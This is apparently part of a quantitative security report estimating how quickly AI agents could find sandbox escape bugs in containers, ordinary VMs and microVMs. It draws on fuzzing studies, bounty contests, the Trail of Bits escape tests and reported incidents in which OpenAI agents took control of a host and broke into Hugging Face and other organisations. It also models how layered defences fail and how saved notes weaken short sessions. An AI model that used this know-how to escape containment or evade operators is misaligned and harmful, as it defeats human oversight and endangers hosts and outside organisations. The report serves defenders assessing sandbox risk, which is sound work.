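Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern by experiment. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and calculated what would have happened if the fuzzers had produced inputs faster. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. With 512 machines, the time to find one set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each doubling added only about as many new bugs as the one before.

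They illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker who then used 250 million machines for a month would also find about five. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth about 0.75 bugs. (Böhme and Falk give an attacker with 5 million machines a 15% chance, at most, of finding a bug. By this arithmetic it should be at least one in two.)

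The two models agree because they make nearly the same assumption about rarity. If bugs are spread evenly from common to very rare, multiplying the effort by a fixed factor always uncovers the next batch. Böhme and Falk note that their result fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find or only one is left. In either case, doubling the machines would roughly double the chance of success, up to a limit.

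Under both models, a sandbox's developer has an advantage over the agent if the developer searches first, with the same tool and a much larger budget. With K = 5, an agent that searched for 1% as long as the developer had would have about a 5% chance of finding anything, rising to 97% if it searched for as long as the developer had.

### When a new kind of searcher arrives

In Anderson's model, t includes only testing that could have found the same bugs. How a new searcher can change the result depends on whether it is only faster or finds different bugs easy to spot.

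Suppose people have tested a program for 100,000 hours and K is 5, so they now find one bug per 20,000 hours. A tool that finds every bug ten times as fast would start at one per 2,000 hours, but it would soon face the same diminishing returns and find only about 3.5 bugs in its first 10,000 hours.

A tool with entirely different strengths would start almost from zero, because the people would have removed few of the bugs it finds easily. If K is also 5 for this tool, it would find about 23 bugs between its hundredth and ten-thousandth hour. Anderson writes that experienced testers know this effect well. After one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second tester may quickly find several more bugs.

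Böhme and Falk's result explicitly assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Security practitioners who commented on it said that a better fuzzer could find a given bug with orders of magnitude less effort. An agent that reads code departs even further from that assumption, because a bug that only one input in a trillion would trigger may be obvious from the code. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that years of heavy fuzzing had missed.

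A long search can also reach new code without changing tools. When Böhme and Falk ran one fuzzer on the software library libxml2 for three months, its code coverage levelled off, with no sign that it would rise again, and then suddenly increased.

OpenAI's kernel searches fit the idea of a new searcher better than the idea of a shrinking supply. The October run cost 2.4 times as much as the July run and found 5.7 times as many flaws. With an unchanged tool, it should have found less than 2.4 times as many, and fewer still after three months of fixing. If all 948 flaws from the October run were already in the kernel in July, the July run found at most 18% of the flaws available. If only half of them were, the limit would be about 35%. Most of the 948 were probably there, because kernel flaws usually last for years.

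Despite these results, each model may still be using up the flaws it can find, while the next model exposes a new set before maintainers can fix the old one. OpenAI could test this by running the October model again on a kernel with all 948 flaws fixed. If the model found far fewer flaws, that would mean the supply is limited for a given model, and a sandbox's developer could find and fix those flaws before deploying an agent based on that model.

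Among maintainers, curl's Daniel Stenberg came closest to reporting that no bugs were left. In August 2026, he announced that two leading AI systems could find nothing more in curl's code. AISLE's system then found six more vulnerabilities, and an Anthropic scan in November added five that the maintainers provisionally accepted, all of low severity. Curl does seem to have few flaws left, at least serious ones, but some remained when the first two systems could find no more.

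Firefox's bug counts have also fallen since their peak in Firefox 150. The models may have cleared some of the backlog, but the browser's faster release schedule makes recent versions hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Estimating how many bugs are left

Ecologists have a way to estimate the number of fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for bugs. Suppose that one search finds a bugs and a second search finds b, with c in common. The second search has found the share c/a of the first search's bugs. If the searches are independent, it should have found about the same share of all the bugs, so the total is approximately

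N = ab/c.

If two searches each find 100 bugs and have 50 in common, the estimated total is 100 × 100/50 = 200. Together they have found 150, so about 50 remain.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes independence. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of two groups of 100 bugs each. The first search again has a 90% chance of finding each bug in group A and a 10% chance for each bug in group B, and every search finds 100 bugs on average.

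| Second search | Chance in group A | Chance in group B | Bugs in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 50% | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| Same strengths | 90% | 10% | 82 | 122 |
| Opposite strengths | 10% | 90% | 18 | 556 |

Two searches with the same strengths keep finding the same easy bugs. The large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything, so the estimate of the total number of bugs is too low. Two searches with opposite strengths find few of the same bugs, so the estimate is too high. Bugs that neither search can find do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

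OpenAI could apply the method to its July and October searches if it counted only the July flaws that were still in the kernel in October. Suppose 120 of the 166 remained and the October search found 100 of them again. The estimate would be 120 × 948/100, or about 1,140 flaws. If it found only 60 of them again, the estimate would be about 1,900. The two models come from the same company and probably have similar strengths, so either figure would be more useful as a minimum than as a best guess.

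The error is most serious for a developer who searches a sandbox's software twice with the same model. In the example, the two searches would together find 118 of an estimated 122 bugs, suggesting that four are left when the true number would be 82.

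## How many of these bugs can open a sandbox

Most of the bugs that remain after a search can't be used to escape a sandbox. An escape bug must do more than crash the machine. It must also be in code that the sandboxed program can reach, and it must work with that program's limited rights.

Each of the 948 kernel flaws from OpenAI's October run let an ordinary user take over a standard Linux machine. A program in a container can usually reach less of the kernel than an ordinary user can, so only some of the 948 would have worked from inside a container. But even if only 1% did, OpenAI's agents would have found nine container escape bugs in ten days.

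Far fewer of these bugs would let an agent escape from a VM, which requires a flaw in the hypervisor or in the parts of the host kernel that serve the guest.

Operators can also remove code, since attackers can't exploit a component that isn't there. E2B, which sells Firecracker sandboxes, says that Copy Fail did not affect its sandboxes and that its kernel leaves out the flawed component. This is a vendor's claim about its own product.

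### Escapes that need several flaws

Escaping a sandbox often takes more than one bug. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in May 2026, one entrant combined four bugs to escape the sandbox of a Microsoft browser (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* lists eight bugs that an agent found while trying to escape an ordinary VM. The agent used four of them together. Of the other four, one was in a feature that was switched off on the test machine, another ran into a separate protection on the host, a third could do only limited damage, and the last was less reliable than what the agent already had.

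If an agent must combine several flaws to escape, the sandbox is well protected when flaws are sparse and poorly protected when they are dense. Suppose an escape takes one flaw in each of four components, and the agent has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw.

| Suitable flaws in each component | Chance of finding one in a given component | Chance of finding one in all four |
|---|---|---|
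| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 88% | 60% |

The operator also benefits from such chains, because fixing any one flaw breaks the chain. The final escape in the Trail of Bits test used three zero-days and a fourth flaw that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but the fix had not reached the test machine's distribution. With that fix installed, the agent would have needed a replacement for the fourth flaw, and how long it would have taken to find one depends on how dense the flaws are.

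### Exposed code by type of sandbox

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code, each with its default settings on the same Linux machine. They ran a data-analysis program in each one and counted how many different system calls the isolation software made to the host's kernel and how many it was allowed to make. They also tested whether a program in the sandbox could reach the kernel feature behind each of 14 families of known kernel flaws.

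| Product | Type of sandbox | System calls made | System calls allowed | Flaw families within reach (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Container with a separate program that handles system calls | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filtered, not counted | 12 |

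The number of system calls made follows the expected order, with the microVMs lowest, gVisor in the middle and the container highest. The number of reachable flaw families, in the last column, does not, because the container falls within the three microVMs' range of 7 to 12. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's figures for flaw families therefore do not support their conclusion that the types of sandbox "separate cleanly on every architectural axis".

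Those figures probably make microVMs look worse than they are. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and that the outcome depends partly on the guest's kernel version. The host's kernel handles requests from a program in Daytona's container. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel may handle them, and a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the VM. Arrakis's figure of 12 is therefore not evidence that Arrakis is easier to escape than Daytona.

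The table also suggests that small interfaces can grow. gVisor was allowed 84 system calls here, compared with at most 68 in the versions that Anjali and colleagues examined, though some of the difference may come from how each team counted.

The comparison leaves out ordinary VMs, but the Trail of Bits list includes flaws in the extra code they run. Five of the eight flaws were in QEMU or a library that supports it, and Firecracker uses neither. Two more were in KVM, which Firecracker uses. Replacing QEMU with a minimal program therefore removes much of the exposed code but leaves the part in the host's kernel.

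### Advisories and prices

Published advisories are a poor measure of how many escape bugs a sandbox contains. The software behind microsandbox had no published CVEs, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour because its developers run no public fuzzer and there is no academic study of it. Cloud Hypervisor had the best record among the four systems with any CVEs, yet the product built on it had the most reachable flaw families.

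The Linux kernel has the opposite problem, because its list of flaws is long but nobody is known to have used most of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes more than two dozen kernel flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. That total is equal to about 0.4% of the 6,464 kernel CVEs, from a little over two years, that Przymus and colleagues studied. The true share of usable flaws must be higher, because CISA can list only attacks that somebody noticed, and most attackers need only a few reliable exploits.

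Advisories that describe how to escape from a guest to its host are more informative, and they used to appear less than once a year, according to MIT's notes. Between July and October 2026, at least two such flaws in Linux became public, as well as the chain from the Trail of Bits test. Three cases in about four months are too few to estimate a new rate reliably, but the old rate is clearly out of date.

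Bounties offer another sign of scarcity, because a buyer has to pay more for something that few people can supply.

| What the buyer paid for | Price |
|---|---|
| An exploit for Red Hat Linux that used two bugs, one already known | $7,000 |
| A zero-day at Pwn2Own 2026, average of the first 39 | $23,300 |
| A critical flaw in Vercel's microVM sandbox | $25,000–$50,000 |
| A Linux flaw that leads from a guest VM to its host | $250,000 |

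Childs reports the first two prices and says the contest had paid $908,750 for 39 zero-days after two days. The entrant with the Red Hat exploit would probably have earned more if both bugs had been new. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the $250,000. Vercel, a cloud company, set its own prices for a contest in August.

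The prices support the view that VM escapes are much scarcer than ordinary kernel exploits, but they don't show how much scarcer. In the same summer, Google and Vercel set prices that differed by a factor of five for flaws with similar effects. Prices also depend on how much the buyer stands to lose, and they may take months to reflect new search tools. OpenAI's October run cost $1,279 per kernel flaw, so Google's payment would have covered the cost of finding about 195 of them. If agents could find VM escapes that cheaply, many people would soon be selling them and the price should fall.

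These flaws also stop being scarce on the day they are published. A few weeks after the flaw that Google had paid for became public, the agent in the Trail of Bits test built an exploit for it in about an hour with no public exploit to copy, and the attempt crashed the host.

### Tests and incidents in 2026

Several organisations have now observed agents either leaving sandboxes or failing to leave them. The table covers AISI's benchmark, the Trail of Bits test from August and SecurityWeek's account of two incidents at OpenAI in July.

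| Case | Sandbox | State of the software | Time or budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Containers | Known weaknesses, left in deliberately | Up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt | Reliable escapes from common misconfigurations, none in the hardest scenarios |
| Trail of Bits | Ordinary VM | Recent kernel fixes missing | About 1 hour | Host crashed |
| Trail of Bits | Ordinary VM | All of the distribution's updates installed | Not stated | Escape |
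| Trail of Bits | Ordinary VM | QEMU rebuilt from the latest source | About 12 hours | Escape |
| Trail of Bits | Firecracker VM | Some upstream kernel fixes missing | Not stated | Host crashed, no escape |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Container | Published kernel flaw not yet fixed | Not stated | Control of the host |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | Restricted test environment | Zero-day in a supporting service | Not stated | Agents broke into other organisations' systems |

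AISI used 18 scenarios and estimated that the hardest would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Each doubling of the computation budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated the public version, but a test built from known weaknesses can't measure how often agents would find new ones.

The Trail of Bits test comes much closer to that. The tester counts three escapes, though in the first the host crashed before the agent had read the file it was meant to steal. The agent, which used the model GPT-5.6-Cyber, had some advantages that a contained agent would lack. It started outside the VM and logged in, so its work could survive a VM crash, and the tester restarted the machine by hand whenever it froze. An agent confined to the VM might lose its progress with every crash. Repeated crashes would also alert an attentive operator.

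The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, though it froze the machine through kernel flaws that the upstream developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" and says the agent might have succeeded with more time. One failed attempt on one machine is weak evidence of how long Firecracker would stay secure.

In the OpenAI incidents, nobody had asked the agents to test the sandbox. On 19 July, some of them noticed that the machine running their container had a recently published flaw, adapted an existing exploit and took control of the machine. From there they moved through the connected environment. Because the flaw was already known, promptly updating the machine would have prevented the escape.

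In the other incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. They had found a zero-day in a server that supplies software packages. An agent can therefore reach code in every service the sandbox is allowed to contact, and a count of system calls does not include that code.

### Vercel's bounty as a measurement

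The best public test of a hardened sandbox is a contest that Vercel (2026) held from 18 August to 1 September. It offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running untrusted code. Customers' code runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and a firewall on the host checks the connections it makes. Vercel assumes that the code is fully hostile and has taken control of the guest's kernel. It regards the container as a convenience for developers, so escaping only the container earned no reward.

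Vercel paid only for flaws that researchers demonstrated on a live sandbox, with rewards from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $50,000 for the most serious. The pool would have covered 20 reports at the highest reward. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, reports that the final tally contained one critical finding. Yibelo had found the underlying flaw within three days.

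The flaw was in Linux's own networking code, which runs in the host's kernel. Early coverage, such as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), described it as a flaw in KVM, but The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) later gave a more precise account. Firerun gives the reported payout as $50,000. Yibelo read host memory from inside Vercel's live sandboxes, but he took full control of a host only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

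The contest turned up one serious flaw in two weeks of open searching. With a count of one, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.03 to 5.6 per two weeks, and the unknown number of participants adds further uncertainty. The count may also be too low, because a researcher with a flaw that opened many companies' VMs could have earned five times as much from Google and so had a reason to keep it out of the contest.

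Yibelo told The Hacker News that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the investigation and checked its results, so this was not a test of an agent working alone. Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the same sandbox. The model studied the guest's kernel and built its own testing tools, but it did not escape. As with curl, one search found nothing shortly before another succeeded.

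### Whether layers multiply safety

Operators often stack several layers so that an agent has to break all of them. If two layers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A third such layer would reduce it to 0.1%.

This calculation is wrong if the layers rely on the same component. Let c be the chance that the shared component fails, which opens every layer at once, and let s be the chance that a layer fails for a reason of its own. The chance that both layers fail is then

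c + (1 − c)s².

The table keeps each layer's overall chance of failing at 10% and varies only how much of that risk comes from the shared component.

| Chance that the shared component fails | Both of two layers fail | All of three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

At a shared risk of 5%, a third layer hardly helps. Halving the shared component's risk would help much more, lowering the chance that two layers both fail from 5.3% to about 2.8%.

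The host's kernel is a shared component of this kind. It enforces the limits on Firecracker's own system calls and contains KVM, which keeps the guest separate. Vercel runs its firewall on the host so that code in the sandbox can't switch it off, but a program with full control of the host presumably could. The flaw Yibelo found was in the layer below Firecracker, so Firecracker's small, carefully written code didn't stop it.

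Spreading agents across two cloud providers may not help. Almost every large cloud separates its customers with the same layer of Linux, according to The Hacker News, so one flaw could break the boundaries on both.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any code, because the same agent attacks all of them. Suppose that nobody knows how capable a new model is. If it is strong, each layer has a 19% chance of failing, and if it is weak, the chance is 1%. With even odds between the two, each layer has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that both fail is

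½ × 0.19² + ½ × 0.01² = 1.8%.

That is nearly twice the figure for independent layers. Using very different software for each layer would make it less likely that one flaw opens both, but it would not reduce this uncertainty.

Some protections that look like layers are separate borders, and each added border raises the risk that containment fails. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. An agent could have used it to send data to forbidden destinations without leaving the VM. If containment means that the agent neither reaches the host nor sends data out, it fails when either border fails. With two independent borders that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

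## Estimating the time to the first escape bug

The finding rate, g, depends on how many usable escape bugs a sandbox contains and how easily the agent finds them. If N such bugs are within the agent's reach, and it has a chance q of finding each one on a given day, then

g = N × q.

If there are 20 bugs and each has a 0.1% chance of being found per day, g is 0.02 a day. If some bugs are easier to find than others, g is the sum of their individual chances.

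T is the time until the agent finds its first usable bug. The chance that the agent still has nothing after t days is

e^(−gt).

The average of T is 1/g, or 50 days in the example, but a single search can be much shorter or longer. The agent would have a 5% chance of finding an escape bug within 2.6 days, a 50% chance within 35 days, and a 5% chance of still not having found one after 150 days.

The formula makes six assumptions:

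1. The agent searches from the start and keeps up the same pace.
2. Its finds are independent, and its daily chance of finding a given bug doesn't change.
3. One bug is enough for an escape.
4. The agent can use a bug as soon as it finds it.
5. The sandbox's software stays the same.
6. The agent's ability stays the same.

None of these assumptions is exactly true. Escapes from ordinary VMs often need several bugs, for example, and models keep improving. The estimates below start from the simple formula and then relax the ones that matter most.

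### Containers

For a container, OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel supplies most of the numbers. Let c be the cost of finding one kernel flaw, u the share of those flaws that work from inside the container, and s the agent's daily spending on search. Then

g = s × u / c.

The October run cost $1,279 per flaw. Nobody has published a figure for u, so the table assumes 1% or 10%. Finding one container escape bug would cost about $128,000 at 1% or $12,800 at 10%.

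| Daily spending on search | Average time if 10% are usable | Average time if 1% are usable |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 128 days | 3.5 years |
| $1,000 | 13 days | 128 days |
| $10,000 | 31 hours | 13 days |
| $121,000 (the October run) | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |

Only spending on searching for flaws counts. An agent that uses $1,000 of computation a day but spends nearly all of it on its assigned work belongs in the top row or above it.

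Small searches add up across many agents. If an agent spends $10 on searching during a task, it has less than a 0.1% chance of finding an escape bug, even if 10% of kernel flaws are usable. Over a thousand such tasks, the agents spend $10,000, and the chance that at least one finds an escape bug is 54%, or 8% if only 1% of flaws are usable. This assumes that the agents don't all look at the same code.

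The share of usable flaws may be above 10% for a container with default settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a program in Daytona's container could reach the features behind 11 of 14 families of kernel flaws. If the same share of OpenAI's flaws were usable, an escape bug would cost about $1,600. That is close to the lowest possible cost, because an attacker cannot exploit every flaw in the features a program can reach.

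Copy Fail also suggests a high share, though it is only one flaw, and a famous one. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, puts sandboxes for AI-written code in the group most at risk from it.

The share also depends on the agent's skill, because an agent that invents techniques can use flaws that a weaker agent could not. OpenAI examined 166 of the exploits from its October run and, according to Radar Digital, identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted.

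The cost per flaw is much less uncertain. It was about $3,090 in July, and using that figure would make the estimates only 2.4 times as long. The October run also produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information, which the total of 948 excludes. If each demonstrated a separate flaw and leaking information counted as an escape, the cost per flaw would fall to about $980.

### Ordinary virtual machines

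For ordinary VMs, the most relevant public data point is the Trail of Bits agent's escape, which took about 12 hours and used three zero-days. The agent had earlier crashed the host in one hour, but it used a published flaw, so that result is better evidence about patching than about undiscovered bugs.

Even one observed duration, here 12 hours, gives a range for the average. If the true average were 3.3 hours, a search would last 12 hours or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 20 days, a search would succeed within 12 hours only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average is therefore 3.3 hours to 20 days.

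The true average for a fully patched VM may be towards the long end of the range. The agent's chain included a kernel flaw that already had a fix upstream, and the tester restarted the host whenever it froze. People are also more likely to publish a test that succeeds. If ten people had each run the same test for 12 hours and only the one who succeeded had written about it, the best estimate would be one escape per 120 hours (five days) of testing.

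On the other hand, the target was harder to attack than a typical VM. Trail of Bits had rebuilt QEMU from the latest source with only the features the tester needed, so it exposed less code than usual.

The 12 hours can't be compared directly with the times for containers, because the agent used many helper agents and the cost of the run isn't public. Still, a container is normally easier to escape than a VM. If this agent can escape a VM in 12 hours, the estimate of 128 days for a container at $1,000 a day looks too long, unless the run was very expensive or very lucky.

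### Minimal virtual machines

Vercel's contest lasted 14 days and produced one critical finding, so the simplest estimate is one per 14 days of the contest. The 95% confidence interval runs from one per 2.5 days to one per 18 months.

Fourteen days is a better period to use than the 46 days from the contest's opening to 3 October, when Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw, according to Firerun. The contest had closed by then, and much of the extra time went on checking and reporting a flaw that Yibelo had first found within three days. Using 46 days would give a more reassuring interval, from one find per 8 days to one per five years.

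Using only those three days would also be wrong, because it would ignore eleven more days in which no other entrant reported a critical flaw.

The answer also depends on what counts as an escape. If only full control of a live host counts, the contest produced no escapes, because Yibelo did this only on his own machines. If a search finds nothing in t days, the 95% upper limit on the rate g is about 3/t, because a higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time. With t = 14, the average time to an escape would be at least 14/3, or about 4.7 days, with no upper limit.

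A count of zero would probably overstate the sandbox's security. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo's flaw, known as PwnEscape, was later used to demonstrate an escape from Firecracker. That work was finished after the contest had ended.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much searching the entrants did. The 14-day figure is for all of them combined, including people who used AI. If together they searched as effectively as ten copies of a particular agent, one copy would need 140 days on average, or 3.8 years if they matched a hundred copies.

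Some separate evidence suggests that strong agents can break hardened VMs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), which describes a large-scale test of the company's own containment, lists "Escaping hardened virtual machines" among its agents' findings. That result can't simply be added to Vercel's count because the sandbox and the amount of search were different.

A failed search, such as the Trail of Bits attempt on Firecracker, proves little unless it is long. After a failed search of 12 hours, the average time to find an escape bug could still be as short as four hours. To show with 95% confidence that the average is more than a year, a developer would need three years of failed searching. A hundred copies of the agent could do that in 11 days if they didn't duplicate one another's work.

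The three estimates are:

| Sandbox | Who searches | Average time to the first find | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | An agent spending $1,000 a day | 13 to 128 days | Assumed share of usable flaws |
| Ordinary VM | GPT-5.6-Cyber and its helper agents | 3.3 hours to 20 days | One escape in 12 hours |
| Minimal VM | All entrants in Vercel's contest | 2.5 days to 18 months | One find in 14 days |

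This is not a ranking of the sandboxes, because the amount of search is different in each row.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table gives the change in the estimated time when one input moves across its plausible range and the others stay fixed.

| Sandbox | Input | Range | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Daily spending | $100 to $121,000 | 1,210-fold |
| Container | Share of usable flaws | 1% to 10% | 10-fold |
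| Container | Cost per kernel flaw | $1,279 to $3,090 | 2.4-fold |
| Ordinary VM | Luck in a single run | 95% interval | 146-fold |
| Minimal VM | Luck in a single contest | 95% interval | 220-fold |
| Minimal VM | Entrants' combined effort | 1 to 100 agents | 100-fold |
| Minimal VM | Length of the search | 14 to 46 days | 3.3-fold |

For containers, the amount of search affects the estimate most by far. Once an operator has settled how much searching an agent could do, the largest unknown is the share of flaws that are usable inside a container. Researchers could measure that share by trying OpenAI's 948 exploits inside common containers.

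For VMs, the largest uncertainty comes from having only one event. If ten contests like Vercel's produced ten critical findings in total, the highest plausible rate would be four times the lowest, instead of 220 times. The contests would also need to record how much searching took place, or the result still couldn't be applied to a particular agent.

### What human-era lifetimes would have predicted

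Before AI agents searched the kernel, each vulnerability had a hazard of about 1/4 per year. New searchers multiply this hazard by a factor k, and the October run gives a rough estimate of k.

Suppose the run found a share f of the kernel's privilege-escalation flaws in ten days. Each flaw's daily hazard of being found was then −ln(1 − f)/10, compared with 0.25/365 in the human era.

| Share of flaws found | k for the whole run | k for each $1,000 a day |
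|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 101 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 336 | 2.8 |

A forecast based only on human-era lifetimes would therefore be 15 to 340 times too long for a search as large as OpenAI's. For an agent that spends $1,000 a day, the same forecast would be at most eight times too long or too short. That budget now buys very roughly as much bug discovery in the kernel as the whole human community used to provide.

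These values of k are probably somewhat too high, because human-era lifetimes include the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it.

Browser sandboxes offer a more direct comparison, since people have long built full escapes from them on purpose. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), from the security company XBOW, describes a set of three flaws that let a web page run code outside Chrome's sandbox. Before language models, such a project would have taken a team of four about six to nine months. XBOW's first submission took two months, and the one for which Google paid $250,000 took six days. A forecast based on the older figure would have been 30 to 45 times too long for the six-day submission.

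XBOW sells automated security testing, and its figure for human teams is an estimate. Its staff also directed the work, so six days is not how long an unattended agent would need. But Google's payment confirms the result was real. Anthropic reports a similar case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

### How fast the finding rate may grow

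Doubling g halves the average time to the first find. Time horizons are the closest regular measurements we have for judging how often g might double. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Both models are older than those in OpenAI's October run and the Trail of Bits test.

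AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Including Mythos Preview shortens the estimate to four months.

These trends are imprecise. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much better the newest models are. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), so its results understate what models can do with more tokens. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

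A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. A value of g measured for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double g. If flaws are spread evenly from easy to very hard, each doubling might only bring about the same number of new flaws within reach. If an escape needs several flaws, the effect can be much larger. Suppose an escape needs one flaw in each of four components, and the chance of finding each rises from 10% to 20%. The chance of finding all four then rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, a 16-fold increase.

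OpenAI's kernel searches come closer to measuring g itself. They found 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar in October as in July. If the two runs were three months apart and growth was steady, flaws found per dollar doubled about every 2.4 months, but two runs are too few to establish a trend.

The next table gives the time by which the agent has an even chance of finding an escape bug, assuming that g doubles as fast as AISI's time horizons.

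| Average time at the starting rate | No growth | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9.7 days | 9.6 days | 9.5 days |
| 1 year | 8.3 months | 6.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 18 months | 13 months |

Growth in agent capability matters most for the strongest sandboxes and hardly affects those that would fail within weeks anyway. A sandbox that would last 3.5 years against today's agent might last little more than one year if the operator keeps replacing the agent with newer models.

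### Handicaps of a contained agent

Most contained agents are worse equipped than the agents behind these estimates. The agent in the Trail of Bits test could download source code and research papers. An agent without internet access would have only what it learned in training and what it finds in the sandbox, and it might not know which version of the software the host runs. If these limits made it ten times less effective, g would fall tenfold, and the average time for a container at $1,000 a day would rise from 13–128 days to between 128 days and 3.5 years.

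Secrecy about the software is a weak protection, however, because somebody outside the sandbox could search the public code and pass on the result.

A contained agent may also have nowhere to test its exploits. OpenAI's agents tested theirs in separate VMs, where a crash did no harm. An agent with no copy of its host has to make its first attempt on the real one. If half of such attempts crash the host, and the operator removes the agent after a crash, half of the agents that find a bug will never get to use it.

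Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving them a fresh environment each time. How much this helps depends on how many steps an escape takes. The following example compares an escape that needs one discovery with an escape that needs four in sequence. Each takes 12 hours of searching on average, and the agent loses all progress between sessions.

| | Chance of escape if one find is enough | Chance of escape if four finds are needed |
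|---|---|---|
| One session of 12 hours | 63% | 57% |
| Twelve separate sessions of one hour | 63% | 0.5% |

Short sessions don't help against an escape that needs only one bug, because every hour of searching is equally likely to find it. They are very effective against an escape that needs a long chain of bugs, but much of that benefit is lost if the agent can save notes between sessions, such as in a shared folder or a memory feature.

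Another objection is that most agents have no reason to look for a way out. The estimates all assume the agent is searching. Marchand and colleagues likewise designed their test around a motivated attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were already looking for things to exploit because they were taking part in an evaluation that, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), prompted them to pursue advanced exploitation, without the safeguards that released models have.

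If an agent has a chance m of searching at all, its chance of finding an escape bug by day t is

m × (1 − e^(−gt)),

which can never be higher than m. Suppose that m is 1% and a search takes 13 days on average. A single agent would then have a 0.9% chance of finding an escape bug within 30 days. With 100 agents that decide independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Copies of one model with similar instructions will probably not decide independently. They may all leave the sandbox alone, or many may start searching at once, in which case g rises with the number of copies.

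The cost of the first find can also differ greatly from the average. If an escape bug costs $128,000 on average, the formula gives a 5% chance of finding one for less than $6,600 and a 5% chance of spending more than $383,000. The average may overstate the cost of a first find, because bugs become scarcer as the search goes on. If OpenAI's run found half of the available flaws, and all were equally hard to find, flaws at the start would have cost about $920 each, compared with the average of $1,279. If some were much easier to find than others, the first would have cost even less.

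## Patch speed and the bugs already known

An agent trying to leave its sandbox may not need to find a new flaw. When developers publish a fix, they reveal that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, and an agent can use that flaw until the operator installs the fix. During that time, the finding rate g matters much less.

Cutting the agent off from the internet only partly solves this, because the agent may already know about flaws that became public before its training data ended. A host many months behind on updates is therefore still at risk.

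### From report to running host

A fix goes through four stages before it protects a sandbox. Maintainers write it after receiving a report, the project includes it in a release, a distribution packages that release, and the operator installs the package and restarts the host. The patch window, W, is the part of this process after the flaw or its fix becomes public.

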